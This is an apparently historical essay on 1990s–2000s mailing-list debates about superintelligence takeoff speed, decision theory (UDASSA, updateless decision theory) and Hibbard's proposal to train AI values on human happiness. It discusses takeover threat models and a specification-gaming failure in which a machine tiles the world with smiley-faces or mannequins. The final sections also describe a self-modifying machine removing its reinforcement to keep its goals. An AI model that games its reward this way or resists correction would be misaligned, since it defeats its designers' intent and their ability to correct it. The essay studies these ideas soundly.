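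This is enough to refute the claim that prediction is impossible, but it offers little reassurance. The butterfly's rule works against a hand or a net but not against insecticide. Roaches evolved their good habits over countless generations in which roaches with worse habits died, and people might not get a second attempt. Insects also don't control humans. Controlling a creature requires knowing how it will react to the controls, whereas a rough idea of what it does is enough to avoid it.

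The next day Yudkowsky replied that only three questions mattered: whether superintelligences would still care about efficiency and need our atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would force us to upgrade. If they needed the atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". If they valued us and did not force us to upgrade, we could carry on until we grew up. He said that every question had excellent arguments on both sides, and that the arguments changed monthly. Yudkowsky thus largely conceded Finney's point, because a human can state the facts on which our fate depends. But those facts are mostly about the superintelligences' motives, which humans would find hardest to check.

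Members had already argued about comprehension in July. Damien Sullivan relied on the computer science result that any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," he wrote. In September Yudkowsky asked whether a trained, immortal chimpanzee who simulated your brain by hand would understand your thoughts. Speed is also a practical difficulty. If a mind performs 10^15 operations a second and a person with a pencil can work through one a second, following a single second of the mind's thinking would take the person about 32 million years. Sullivan acknowledged that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it arrived.

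Eugene Leitl took the opposite view, that anything he could meaningfully understand would either not be a superintelligence or be his equal. The next day he tied the insect comparison to speed, arguing that if artificial species could produce a new generation in microseconds and rearrange matter within hours, humanity would have no time to adapt, however well it understood them.

Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, objected that the sciences of mind already have concepts for describing a "zoo of possible minds". He argued that people could work out which kinds somebody might want to build and which kinds selection would favour. Their predictions would gradually become less clear, as predictions usually do, without reaching an abrupt limit. In his replies, Vinge retreated to the claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before, though he still leaned towards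 the stronger version. He also described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine, with a roughly human conscious mind and extraordinarily good intuition.

Bostrom's comment on Vinge gives the best answer to the insect analogy. Insects did not make us, but Bostrom argued that people will make the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and that it will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anybody would build one. Somebody who knew its goal could predict the benches without knowing how it would make them. Similarly, a beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win.

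This kind of prediction helps people who are choosing a machine's goals, provided that the machine ends up with those goals. Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could give it different ones. Such prediction is much less helpful to people who want to keep a machine confined, because they have to anticipate its moves.

### How a mind might improve itself

Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that the main disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginably strange over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge reasoned that natural selection tests designs in the world, that humans test them much faster by imagining the results, and that computers would run such simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress depends on processor speed.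 He objected that growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had since become much faster without much effect on growth.

Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, but that within a few decades they would make up most of it. Problem-solving ability might then grow as fast as computing power. Hanson answered that even then the result might be a doubling every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. It would still be a remarkable change, since an economy that doubles every two years becomes 32 times as large in a decade, while one that doubles every 15 years grows by about 60%.

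Yudkowsky (1998) proposed a more specific mechanism in *Human AI to superhuman*. He described a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. Its intelligence depends on its power (raw computing capacity) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from that capacity). A more intelligent program can optimise its code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. He predicted "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards", explaining on 8 September that each gain in intelligence either brings enough extra efficiency to sustain further gains or doesn't.

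A simple series shows what he meant. If the first improvement is worth 1 unit and each one makes possible another 0.9 times as large, the total gain never exceeds 10 units. If each is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, the first 50 add up to about 1,160 units, and the gains keep growing. A slight difference in how well improvements build on one another can therefore determine whether a program's progress stalls or accelerates.

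Hanson objected, in effect, that the ratio would not stay the same. He argued that people make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as the improvers get smarter. If the ratio starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 each round, the gains grow for about ten rounds, then shrink, and total about 36 units. He added that the whole world economy improves together, mostly through the small changes he had stressed in 1996, and asked why an isolated machine should find a long run of large, easy ones.

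Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to settle the point by looking at AI research. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, argued that if half a dozen big insights explained most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He took this to be plainly false. Yudkowsky answered that general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, and he summarised five AI breakthroughs in a line or two each. His relativity example slightly supports Hanson, because those years are spent learning the smaller ideas that give the two sentences their meaning.

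Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO used its rules of thumb to improve those same rules. Lenat had concluded that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small facts, and had started the Cyc project to do this. Hanson thought Lenat's conclusion was decisive. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong and pointed out that Cyc had missed its major goals. Today's language models are partial evidence for both views. They use neural networks, one of the five ideas on Yudkowsky's list, but they became capable only after training on an enormous amount of text, which supplied the small facts.

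Hanson also observed that breakthroughs in human history had changed the rate of growth without sudden jumps in level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had improved human intelligence, and human intelligence had improved culture, but neither had improved itself. He argued that a seed AI would improve itself, so its progress would follow a different equation, y′ = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the level already reached.

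Whether the equation gives explosive growth depends on how the rate of growth varies with the level. If the rate is proportional to the level, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of the level, the level becomes infinite at a definite date, and if it is proportional to the square root, percentage growth slows down. Yudkowsky had no evidence about which was right, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He had put it forward only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies. He based his forecast on his own design for an AI, an analysis Hanson found too opaque to discuss. On 18 September, under the title he had used on the 10th, Hanson (1998) asked what "rapidly" and "short time" meant. He suggested measuring a machine's intelligence by the income it could earn, and asked why nobody had published a coherent analysis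 in favour of explosive growth.

### Waiting for the rest of the world

The most explicit numbers in the fifteen posts come from an argument on Yudkowsky's website, which Hanson quoted the same day. In the argument, human-equivalent computers take two years to double the speed of computers. Now running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, computing power becomes infinite after four years.

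Hanson replied that doubling the number of hardware researchers would hardly halve the time they needed, and that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware development. Yudkowsky then said he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not a realistic scenario. Sullivan, like Clemmensen in 1996, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would make growth exponential, but not why it would make it explosive.

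More's comment on Vinge helps explain the difference. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, suppliers and slower colleagues, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Suppose that computing power first doubles in two years, with 18 months spent on thinking and six on building and testing, and that each doubling halves only the thinking time. The first three doublings then take 24, 15 and 10.5 months. Progress becomes much faster, but computing power never becomes infinite because every doubling takes at least six months.

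An explosion therefore requires the machines to speed up the physical work as well. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, proposed that this could happen if nanotechnology came first and made it possible to copy human minds into computers. A computer the size of a sugar cube might run such a mind a million times faster than a brain, giving it more than two thousand years of experience in a day. The copied minds would also run their own molecular laboratory, so they would not have to wait for humans. Given enough raw materials, they could design and build much better computers within 24 hours. Nobody would have to work out how to program an AI, but the laboratory, the materials and the means of copying minds would already have to exist, and these include nearly everything that More thought would be slow.

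Hanson left this argument aside because he thought Vinge had rejected it. On 16 September Vinge said he had not rejected it. He thought a very hard (sudden) takeoff was the most likely outcome. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Hanson complained that Vinge had strong opinions about timing but would not defend them, and gave up trying to focus the discussion on Vinge's ideas.

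A week after the official close, Hanson (1998) set out the strongest case he knew for something like a singularity in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*. The world economy's doubling time had fallen in a few abrupt steps, and the pattern suggested that it might fall to two years within decades. He thought this might be because growth was limited by how fast the number of workers could increase, and AIs or copied minds would remove that limit. In June, Hanson (1998) had used a model of investment in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* to estimate that the economy might enter a fast mode in roughly another century and a half. The two calculations described slightly different changes, but the gap between their dates shows how little could be concluded from the historical trend.

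### What each answer means for control

Law and trade don't require much insight into a machine's mind. The machine must respond to gains and losses, as Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to do, and it must not outgrow the courts and police before they can act. If superintelligences are that predictable and their growth is gradual, Hanson's 1996 claim that AIs could police one another looks adequate.

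Hanson had conceded to Bostrom that policing fails if one machine suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others. In that case, the machine's goals matter more than anything else. In May 1998 Clemmensen, who still expected the first superintelligence to take over before a second existed, called its decisions "beyond analysis by humans". If he was right about both, choosing its goals would not help much, because its makers could not tell what those goals would lead it to do. They could only try to prevent the machine from being created or to influence who or what became superintelligent first.

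A member called den Otter proposed that people should become superintelligent themselves, through implants and by copying their minds into computers. They would all watch one another and make the change at the same moment. He told Yudkowsky that the main question should be "what's safer", not what was easier. Yudkowsky had already objected that the plan was too slow, that he trusted humans even less than AIs, and that enhanced humans would build AIs anyway. Den Otter's plan at least starts with minds whose motives we know something about, but it works only if every AI project waits for a slower technology, and he had no way to make them wait.

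Vinge expected an extremely fast transition but hoped for a slow one, because it would be much safer. He imagined two states racing to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and both taking very big risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

The speed of growth matters less than whether one machine gets far ahead of the others. By June 2008 Hanson was writing about growth as fast as many of his opponents had imagined. Econlib (2008) quoted his estimate that, if a new transition followed the pattern of the last two, a world economy that doubled about every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But in his IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that even a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little. In an economy growing that fast, human courts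 would be far too slow, but machines of similar ability could still hold one another in check.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book begins with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson compared it to the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who had planned something similar in 1962. The team introduced the mouse to the public and pioneered networked computers, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson attributed this to tools needing thousands of small insights from a large community, the same argument he had made about AI programmers in 1998. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay partly in how quickly a competitor's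 output becomes an input to its own improvement. They largely agreed that leaked information and shared standards would reduce the leader's advantage, and that designs that depended on a few crucial choices would increase it. Hanson had asked for more precision in 1998, and in a follow-up to the debate, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its assumptions about the returns on investment in intelligence, so that everyone could see which of them history had refuted.

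## From a list about all possible universes to a theory of decision

In 1998, while the Extropians debated how fast a machine could improve itself, subscribers to Dai's new Everything List asked what an observer should expect to see if every possible universe exists. They said very little about controlling AI in the list's early years, and their main debate about whether anyone could program a machine to be friendly didn't take place until 2014. The early discussions led to a theory of how to make decisions, which Dai developed over about twelve years from a puzzle about copied people.

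### Copies, doomsday and the first three papers

The puzzle is older than the list. In September 1997 Dai, then new to the Extropians, sent a message, which Yudkowsky quoted in reply, about an experimenter who puts a volunteer to sleep and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact clone of the volunteer and wakes both people in identical rooms. Dai asked how likely it is that the person answering is the clone. If heads has a probability of 1/2 and you could equally well be either of the two people who then wake, the answer is 1/4. But over many repetitions a third of all the people who wake are clones, which suggests 1/3. Finney proposed defining such probabilities by imagining many repetitions and asking how often the resulting people would have seen each outcome.

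Bostrom connected the puzzle with the Doomsday argument, which draws conclusions about humanity's future from a person's place in the order of human births. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in all, and you learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth. If you are a random human, that birth rank is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, so you should become almost certain that humanity will end early. Bostrom asked for help with the "reference class", the set of beings you might have been. Dai replied that in the copying puzzle the class is clearly your potential clones.

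Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, one of the three papers Dai offered to the new list, examines whether this shift in probability is legitimate. In the other two, Schmidhuber imagined a Great Programmer whose computer runs every computable universe, and Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. In the announcement, Dai also asked why people expect the future to be orderly but less predictable than the past.

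That question is hard if all universes exist, since some of them match ours exactly up to this moment and then dissolve into noise. An observer who wants to predict anything needs a reason to give those universes less weight. A rule that assigns such weights is called a measure. Dai told Bostrom in April 1999 that equal weights don't work because an infinite set of separate possibilities has no uniform distribution. The probabilities must add up to one, but if infinitely many observers each have the same probability, the total is either zero or infinite.

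### Creating a mind and finding it

Dai's own measure came from a thread he started on 14 January 1999. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, imagined a computer running an AI program while a second computer copies the first one's state after every step. The second computer doubles the amount of consciousness if consciousness depends on information, but adds none if it depends on computation. Dai used an AI in the example only because programs are easy to copy. He leaned towards information, since nobody had a formal definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, objected that nobody had a definition of when a physical system contains the proper information either.

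According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai first made the proposal now known as UDASSA in this thread on 21 January. Finney restated it on 30 January. A program that counts will eventually print every possible pattern, including a perfect description of your mind. Because the program is extremely short, it would seem the most likely source of everybody if only program length mattered. Dai's solution was to add the information needed to find the mind in the output. For the counting program, this takes an enormous amount of information because there is so much garbage around each mind.

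Finney applied this to a vat of water, in which some tiny subset of the molecular collisions must match the firing of his neurons. Picking out the right collisions would take a program about as large as a full simulation of his brain, so the vat contributes almost nothing to his consciousness. He found it strange that surrounding noise should matter, because a mind presumably feels the same from the inside with or without it. He also saw no unique way to weigh programs, since one could equally penalise those that take a long time to run. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) later studied both options, one based on the most compact description of a universe and the other on the fastest way of computing everything.

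### The formula and a small case

UDASSA is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Finney defined both parts in *Summary of UDASSA*. For the universal distribution, imagine feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer as its program. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 1/2^n. The measure of a pattern x is the total probability of all the programs p that print it:

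m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The shortest program usually contributes most, so m(x) is roughly 2^(−K), where K is that program's length in bits. Under the self-selection assumption, you then reason as if your present observer-moment, one instant of conscious experience, were randomly selected from all observer-moments using these weights.

Finney expected the shortest program for a human observer-moment to have one part that runs a universe and another that finds the observer in it. In this example, three programs print the same observer-moment, and their lengths are invented and far too small to be realistic.

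| Source | Bits to create | Bits to locate | Contribution to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe A | 10 | 5 | 1/2^15, or 1 in 32,768 |
| Universe B | 8 | 10 | 1/2^18, or 1 in 262,144 |
| Counting program | 3 | 40 | 1/2^43, or about 1 in 9 trillion |

Somebody having this experience should think they are eight times as likely to live in universe A as in universe B, and can ignore the counting program. A second copy in universe A, with an address of the same length, would double that universe's contribution. Finney accepted that even exact copies count, which amounts to the "information" answer to Dai's question about the two computers.

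Finney thought the theory made powerful predictions. The laws of physics should fit into a short program, and the universe should not be much larger than it needs to be to produce people. The future should also not contain vastly more people than are alive today, which is the Doomsday conclusion again. Dai had been more cautious in January 1999. In a message that Finney quoted, he compared an observer to a card player who can already see the hand. The odds of the deal help to explain the hand, but the player gains nothing from them. Dai repeated the next day that an observer could not draw new conclusions from being a random selection.

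### Objections to the measure

Finney collected most of the objections himself. In *Computability of consciousness*, posted to the Extropians list, Finney (1999) had hoped that program length could show objectively why Einstein's brain contained Einstein's mind and Finney's sofa did not. But for any pattern, somebody can design a general-purpose computer on which a tiny program prints it, so with a strange enough computer the sofa would pass the same test. He thought Dai's version helped, because it would go wrong in only a vanishingly small set of worlds. In June 1999 he told the list that critics had rejected a similar idea of his years earlier, partly because the result depends on the choice of computer and partly because no program can compute the length of the shortest program in every case.

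Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, was less hopeful about the choice of machine. The weights that any two machines give a pattern differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be huge. If it takes 100 bits to translate programs from one machine to the other, the weights can differ by a factor of 2^100. He hoped that one machine would eventually turn out to be the natural unit, but conceded that this was rather unlikely. As for computability, he pointed out that people could approximate the weights. Then it occurred to him that if the exact weights determine what we experience, we are in contact with something infinite, which he had argued the day before was impossible.

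Finney credited Dai with another objection, which concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. After 1,000 two-way splits, it takes another 1,000 bits to say which branch an observer is in, so the weight falls by a factor of 2^1000. A single universe with genuine randomness has the same problem, because its program has to include the result of every event. Finney's preferred answer was that quantum events only look random and that a short program generates them, which would make all of history predetermined.

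The page *UDASSA* on Issa Rice's wiki raises a later worry. If one person is three bits easier to locate than another, perhaps by being closer to some natural landmark, that person has eight times the measure. A defender can call this odd but harmless, since nobody would notice. It is not harmless if the weights also measure how much people matter, because one person near the landmark would then count for as much as eight elsewhere.

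The idea nevertheless appeared again in April 2011, when Paul Christiano, who later became a leading alignment researcher, published *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* on LessWrong. Dai commented that this had been his main approach "until I gave it up in favor of UDT", and Christiano then added a note that the idea was the same as Dai's. Rice concludes that Christiano had reinvented it. This is plausible, although many LessWrong readers already knew of Tegmark's multiverse and the universal distribution, which the idea combines.

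### What a choice changes if everything exists

Dai gave up UDASSA because he came to think that people should ask what to do rather than who they are. He had worried about the effects of choices since the list's first months. Normally the effects of a choice are the events that would not have happened without it. But if all universes exist, the whole collection is fixed, and there is no other collection in which you choose differently. Bostrom replied in April 1998 that he did not see why there could not be another collection. He added that people cannot compute everything that follows from a theory of everything, so they still need ordinary probabilities.

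In February 2001, Dai proposed a way around both problems in *no need for anthropic reasoning*. He imagined an oracle built to accomplish a goal but not conscious. Most definitions of the reference class exclude it, so it cannot sensibly ask which observer it is. It can still decide what to do by considering the consequences of each option "if all instances of you were to make that choice". The later theory is built on this idea. One reply, signed "JS" and evidently from Schmidhuber, compared the idea to Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of an ideal AI.

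Finney disagreed with part of this programme. In *relevance of the real measure* (2001), he granted that someone could care only about what happens in an unlikely outcome and bet accordingly, but he expected that person to do badly in practice. He argued that you cannot treat the measure as a matter of taste, because you will probably experience the likely outcome.

Dai kept working on the theory. In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) recommended an article by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. The theory needs such agents, because one that knew every consequence of its own program would already know its decision and have nothing to choose. That June, in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, Dai (2002) attacked the assumption that you should reason as if you were a randomly chosen observer. Dai (2002) soon withdrew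 the claim, explaining that he had forgotten to apply game theory, which is necessary when copies of one person choose separately and their prizes combine. For example, if one copy can win a television, the other might do better to choose a stereo. Tim May, the Cypherpunks co-founder, remained sceptical of the whole subject. In *Quantum Decision Theory*, May (2003) wrote that he had yet to see a bet or action for which many worlds made a difference.

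### The game with 91 copies

On 26 September 2007, Dai described such a bet in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007). A mad scientist has scanned your brain into a computer and will support your family if you win a game. He throws a ten-sided die, and you must guess whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 more copies of you before you guess. All the copies are identical and must give the same answer.

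Of the ten equally likely universes, the one where the die shows 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. You should therefore be 91% confident that the die shows 0. But Dai would answer "no", because your family then gets support in nine of the ten universes, rather than in only one if you answer "yes".

Finney agreed with the answer but not with the conclusion drawn from it. He argued that if the copies lived separate lives for a few days, most people would accept that they were probably among the 91 and would still answer "no" for their family's sake. The 91% could therefore be correct but irrelevant to this bet. Dai replied that if "we end up ignoring it", there was no reason to calculate it. Another member, Stathis Papaioannou, pointed out that the example depends on the family not being copied. If the prize were something each copy enjoyed, "yes" would produce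 91 rewards and "no" only nine.

The game is a sound argument against counting observers, but it is less clear that it is one against UDASSA. When Dai later reposted the argument in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a commenter pointed out that it takes extra bits to say which of the copies you are, which could bring the probability of a 0 back down to 10%. This depends on how the program finds the copies. If it uses a fixed-length address for every place in the universe, 91 copies have 91 times the weight of one, but if it first finds the group and then numbers its members, the copies share the weight of one.

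Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued against the universal distribution because he could not imagine what would justify preferring one machine over another, and because he had learned how small a part of mathematics is computable. He concluded that nobody needs an objective measure, since the weights can express "how much one cares about the outcomes". He also warned that an AI programmed with UDASSA would be "forever stuck" with the belief that nothing uncomputable can exist, whatever it observed. Bruno Marchal, a regular on the list, answered that even a simple system of arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. His answer misses the danger, because a machine could prove that theorem and still assign zero probability to a box that solves uncomputable problems, which no evidence could then raise.

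### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, put the pieces together on LessWrong in August 2009. The reader is to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, a program S that receives its memories and sensory data as an input X and must return an output Y. The world is itself a program, or several programs if S is unsure which world it is in, and these may run S in many places. S considers each possible output, estimates how all the programs would run if it returned that output for X, and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

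choose the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a set of complete histories, one for each program, P_Y(E) is the probability of those histories if S returns Y, and U(E) is their utility. In the die game, S runs in 100 places with the same input. It calculates that "no" pays in nine universes out of ten, without determining which copy it is.

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. One that refuses has $100 either way. Omega does not need to be very reliable, because paying has the higher average as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

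An ordinary agent that has seen heads rules out tails and keeps its money. Dai's algorithm never rules out the other branch, which is why it was later called "updateless decision theory", or UDT. It can still learn. When it predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white, its best policy is to give the same probabilities as ordinary updating, such as 4/9 for red after one red ball has been removed. Dai also suggested Tegmark's multiverse as the default setting, since nobody can rule it out, and this time he allowed for universes that no program can compute.

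Dai says the theory began with the problems of the Everything List. In his retrospective *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he calls anthropic reasoning, the study of what to conclude from being a particular observer, "my original reason" for going updateless. The dates of the posts support this, since the sentence about all instances of you is from 2001. But he says in the 2009 post that he combined ideas from LessWrong with some of his own, and that he wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his "timeless decision theory" soon. Within days, Yudkowsky summarised that theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which says an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. Dai and Yudkowsky had already discussed whether choices matter if every universe exists, on the Extropians list in February 2003.

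### Why AI designers wanted it

People routinely copy software, though copying a person is only a thought experiment. Somebody can run an AI on many machines at once, test it in a simulation or read its code to predict what it will do. Its designers therefore need to know how it should choose when its decision has effects in several places. They also have to consider how it would change itself. Before Omega flips the coin, paying is worth $5,050 and refusing $100, so an ordinary agent that foresaw the game and could rewrite itself would become one that pays. This gives designers who want to know how a self-modifying machine will behave a reason to start with a decision theory it would keep.

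None of this determines what the machine should value. UDT takes the utility function as given, so a machine that wanted to destroy humanity could use it as effectively as a friendly one could. Dai listed how to translate human preferences faithfully into that function as a major open problem. The research agenda of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, makes the same division. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* puts decision theory under reliable agent design and covers value specification in a separate section.

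Dai later became unsure that UDT was on the right track. In January 2011 he was already trying to fix how it handled a case in which two agents do better if both cooperate than if both betray, but each does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. If one has far more time to think, it may simulate the other, learn what it will do and then betray it. His retrospective lists further problems, two of which go back to the Everything List. Papaioannou's point about selfish rewards is still a problem, because UDT assumes that an agent does not care which of its copies it is, and humans seem to care a great deal. Finney's doubt about treating the measure as a matter of taste also remains, and Dai asks where the preferences are supposed to come from if the weights are really preferences.

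## Learning values from human happiness: Hibbard's proposal, 2001 to 2006

Dai's decision theory takes a machine's values as given, so somebody still has to supply them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for computer-graphics specialists, Hibbard (2001) had proposed that people build machines whose "primary, innate emotion" is love for all humans, by which he meant wanting them to be happy and to prosper. A member of the Extropians list had proposed something similar in August 1996, without explaining how a machine would know what was good for people. Hibbard thought a machine could learn this from their faces, voices and body language.

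### How the machine would learn

Hibbard turned to learning because he distrusted written rules. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, so applying them takes judgement, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A year later, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), he argued that laws would be no safeguard if machines interpreted their own, and that cases too complex for humans would overwhelm them if they did the interpreting instead.

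In Hibbard's plan, fairly simple machines first learn to tell happy people from unhappy ones. Engineers then build what these machines have learned into a more powerful machine as its fixed source of reward, so that human happiness reinforces its behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. This machine also learns to predict happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and treats its predictions as rewards. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth.

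The predictions matter because an action's results may arrive long after the action, which makes it hard to tell which earlier action caused them. This is known as the credit assignment problem. Hibbard's solution was to give the machine a model of the world in which it could simulate an action and predict its consequences within moments, as a chess player does when considering a move.

Suppose the machine can give a lonely man a drug that puts his happiness at 9 out of 10 today but at 2 for the next 99 days. It could instead introduce him to people he will come to like, which would put his happiness at 4 today and 7 on each later day. A machine that considers only today chooses the drug. One that adds up all 100 days gets 207 for the drug and 697 for the introductions, so it makes the introductions. But if a better drug kept him at 10 every day, for a total of 1,000, the second machine would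 choose that drug, because looking ahead doesn't change what it counts as happiness.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because it might let unhappy people die. He preferred the example of a mother, who values each of her children and attends to whichever needs her most. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. They would come to want some things for themselves, such as more accurate predictions, but he considered these wants safe because they served human happiness. Their safety depends on the machine having the right idea of human happiness. Clemmensen's machine of 1996, which took apart the sun to get more computing power, also wanted that power only as a means to something else.

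Hibbard's argument against laws also applies to his own plan. Somebody has to decide what counts as happiness in situations that the training examples did not cover. If the machine decides, it is interpreting the rule that is supposed to control it, just as it would with laws.

### The first version of the objection

Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's plan on SL4 before he mentioned smiling faces. On 12 December 2002 he predicted that a simple system run on reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. He assumed that reinforcement changes a machine's goals, so the machine would remove the reinforcement to protect its existing goals. Bostrom had made a similar argument against him in February 1999. The objection is weaker if rewards change only the machine's methods, and Hibbard's 2001 design fixed the source of reward in advance. Yudkowsky also asked a harder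 question, which was how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted.

In May 2003, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about definitions. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's design advice, partly because it left words such as "good" and "valid" undefined. Yudkowsky replied, "Yes, I know," and said that a finished theory would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory data, and computations it could perform. Hibbard's proposal to recognize happiness from smiles and voices came closer to that standard than anything the institute had offered, which also made it easier to see how the proposal might fail.

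Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely. On 29 May Hibbard answered that he did not know exactly how to regulate AI, but favoured regulation because AI would probably be unsafe without it. Yudkowsky replied within two hours. He quoted a standard for recognising happiness in faces, voices and body language, "as trained by human behavior experts", and objected that a pleasure drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it was able to replace humans with mannequins and predicted that it would win the fight.

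This is the earliest known statement of the objection, though SL4's archive may contain an older one. In this version, the famous smiling faces are mannequins, and they come up in a dispute about regulation. Hibbard's saved copy of the message omits the passage, which survives on his website only because he quoted it the next morning.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would build a model in which happiness meant family, friends, freedom and worthwhile work. He argued that a baby starts with simple values about milk, warmth and smiles, which grow into a rich love for its mother. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

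Hibbard's example supports Yudkowsky's argument. Hibbard would refuse the tape because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. If he valued only the sound, understanding how a tape differs from a wife would only help him choose the easier source of it. The comparison with a baby has the same problem as Brin's plan to bring up an AI like a child, because engineers would have to supply the dispositions that a baby inherits.

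### The exchange of June 2006

Yudkowsky brought the smiling faces to a wider audience in a chapter he was writing for Bostrom's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his draft, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of a technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but does not do what its makers expected. He asked whether a superintelligence with such values would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

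On 5 June 2006 Hibbard wrote to SL4 and three other lists, complaining that the chapter confused his idea with primitive neural networks, assumed that engineers would carry the idea out badly, and ignored his newer work. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person does, and tiny pictures would not fool it. The lists may not all have received the whole exchange. On 7 June Hibbard mentioned that his recent posts to extropy-chat had bounced, and asked somebody to forward the message.

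The neural networks came from a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky told more fully in *Magical Categories* in August 2008. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could not find the source and warned that the story might be untrue. Even so, a network that succeeds on one set of examples can fail on examples gathered under different conditions.

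In his first reply, on 6 June, Yudkowsky said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted named opponents and Hibbard had published the idea in "a peer-reviewed AI journal", though it had actually appeared in a graphics column. He argued that the difficulty affected supervised learning in general, in which a machine learns from examples that people have labelled. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns are outweighed by the enormous number of faces.

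Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to claim either that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, and so was no threat, or that it could produce intelligence but would inevitably fail at friendliness. He thought Yudkowsky avoided the choice with the smiley-face example, which assumed a machine intelligent enough to rule the galaxy but unable to tell a picture from a person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of being more concerned with drama than with truth.

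### Understanding people and caring what they mean

On 12 June Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence could tell a smiley-face from a smiling human, but that it might still put them in the same category. In his example, a machine learns from three smiles, labelled positive, and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. When it later encounters a molecular smiley-face, a rule that counts the new object as a smile fits the training examples as well as a rule that doesn't.

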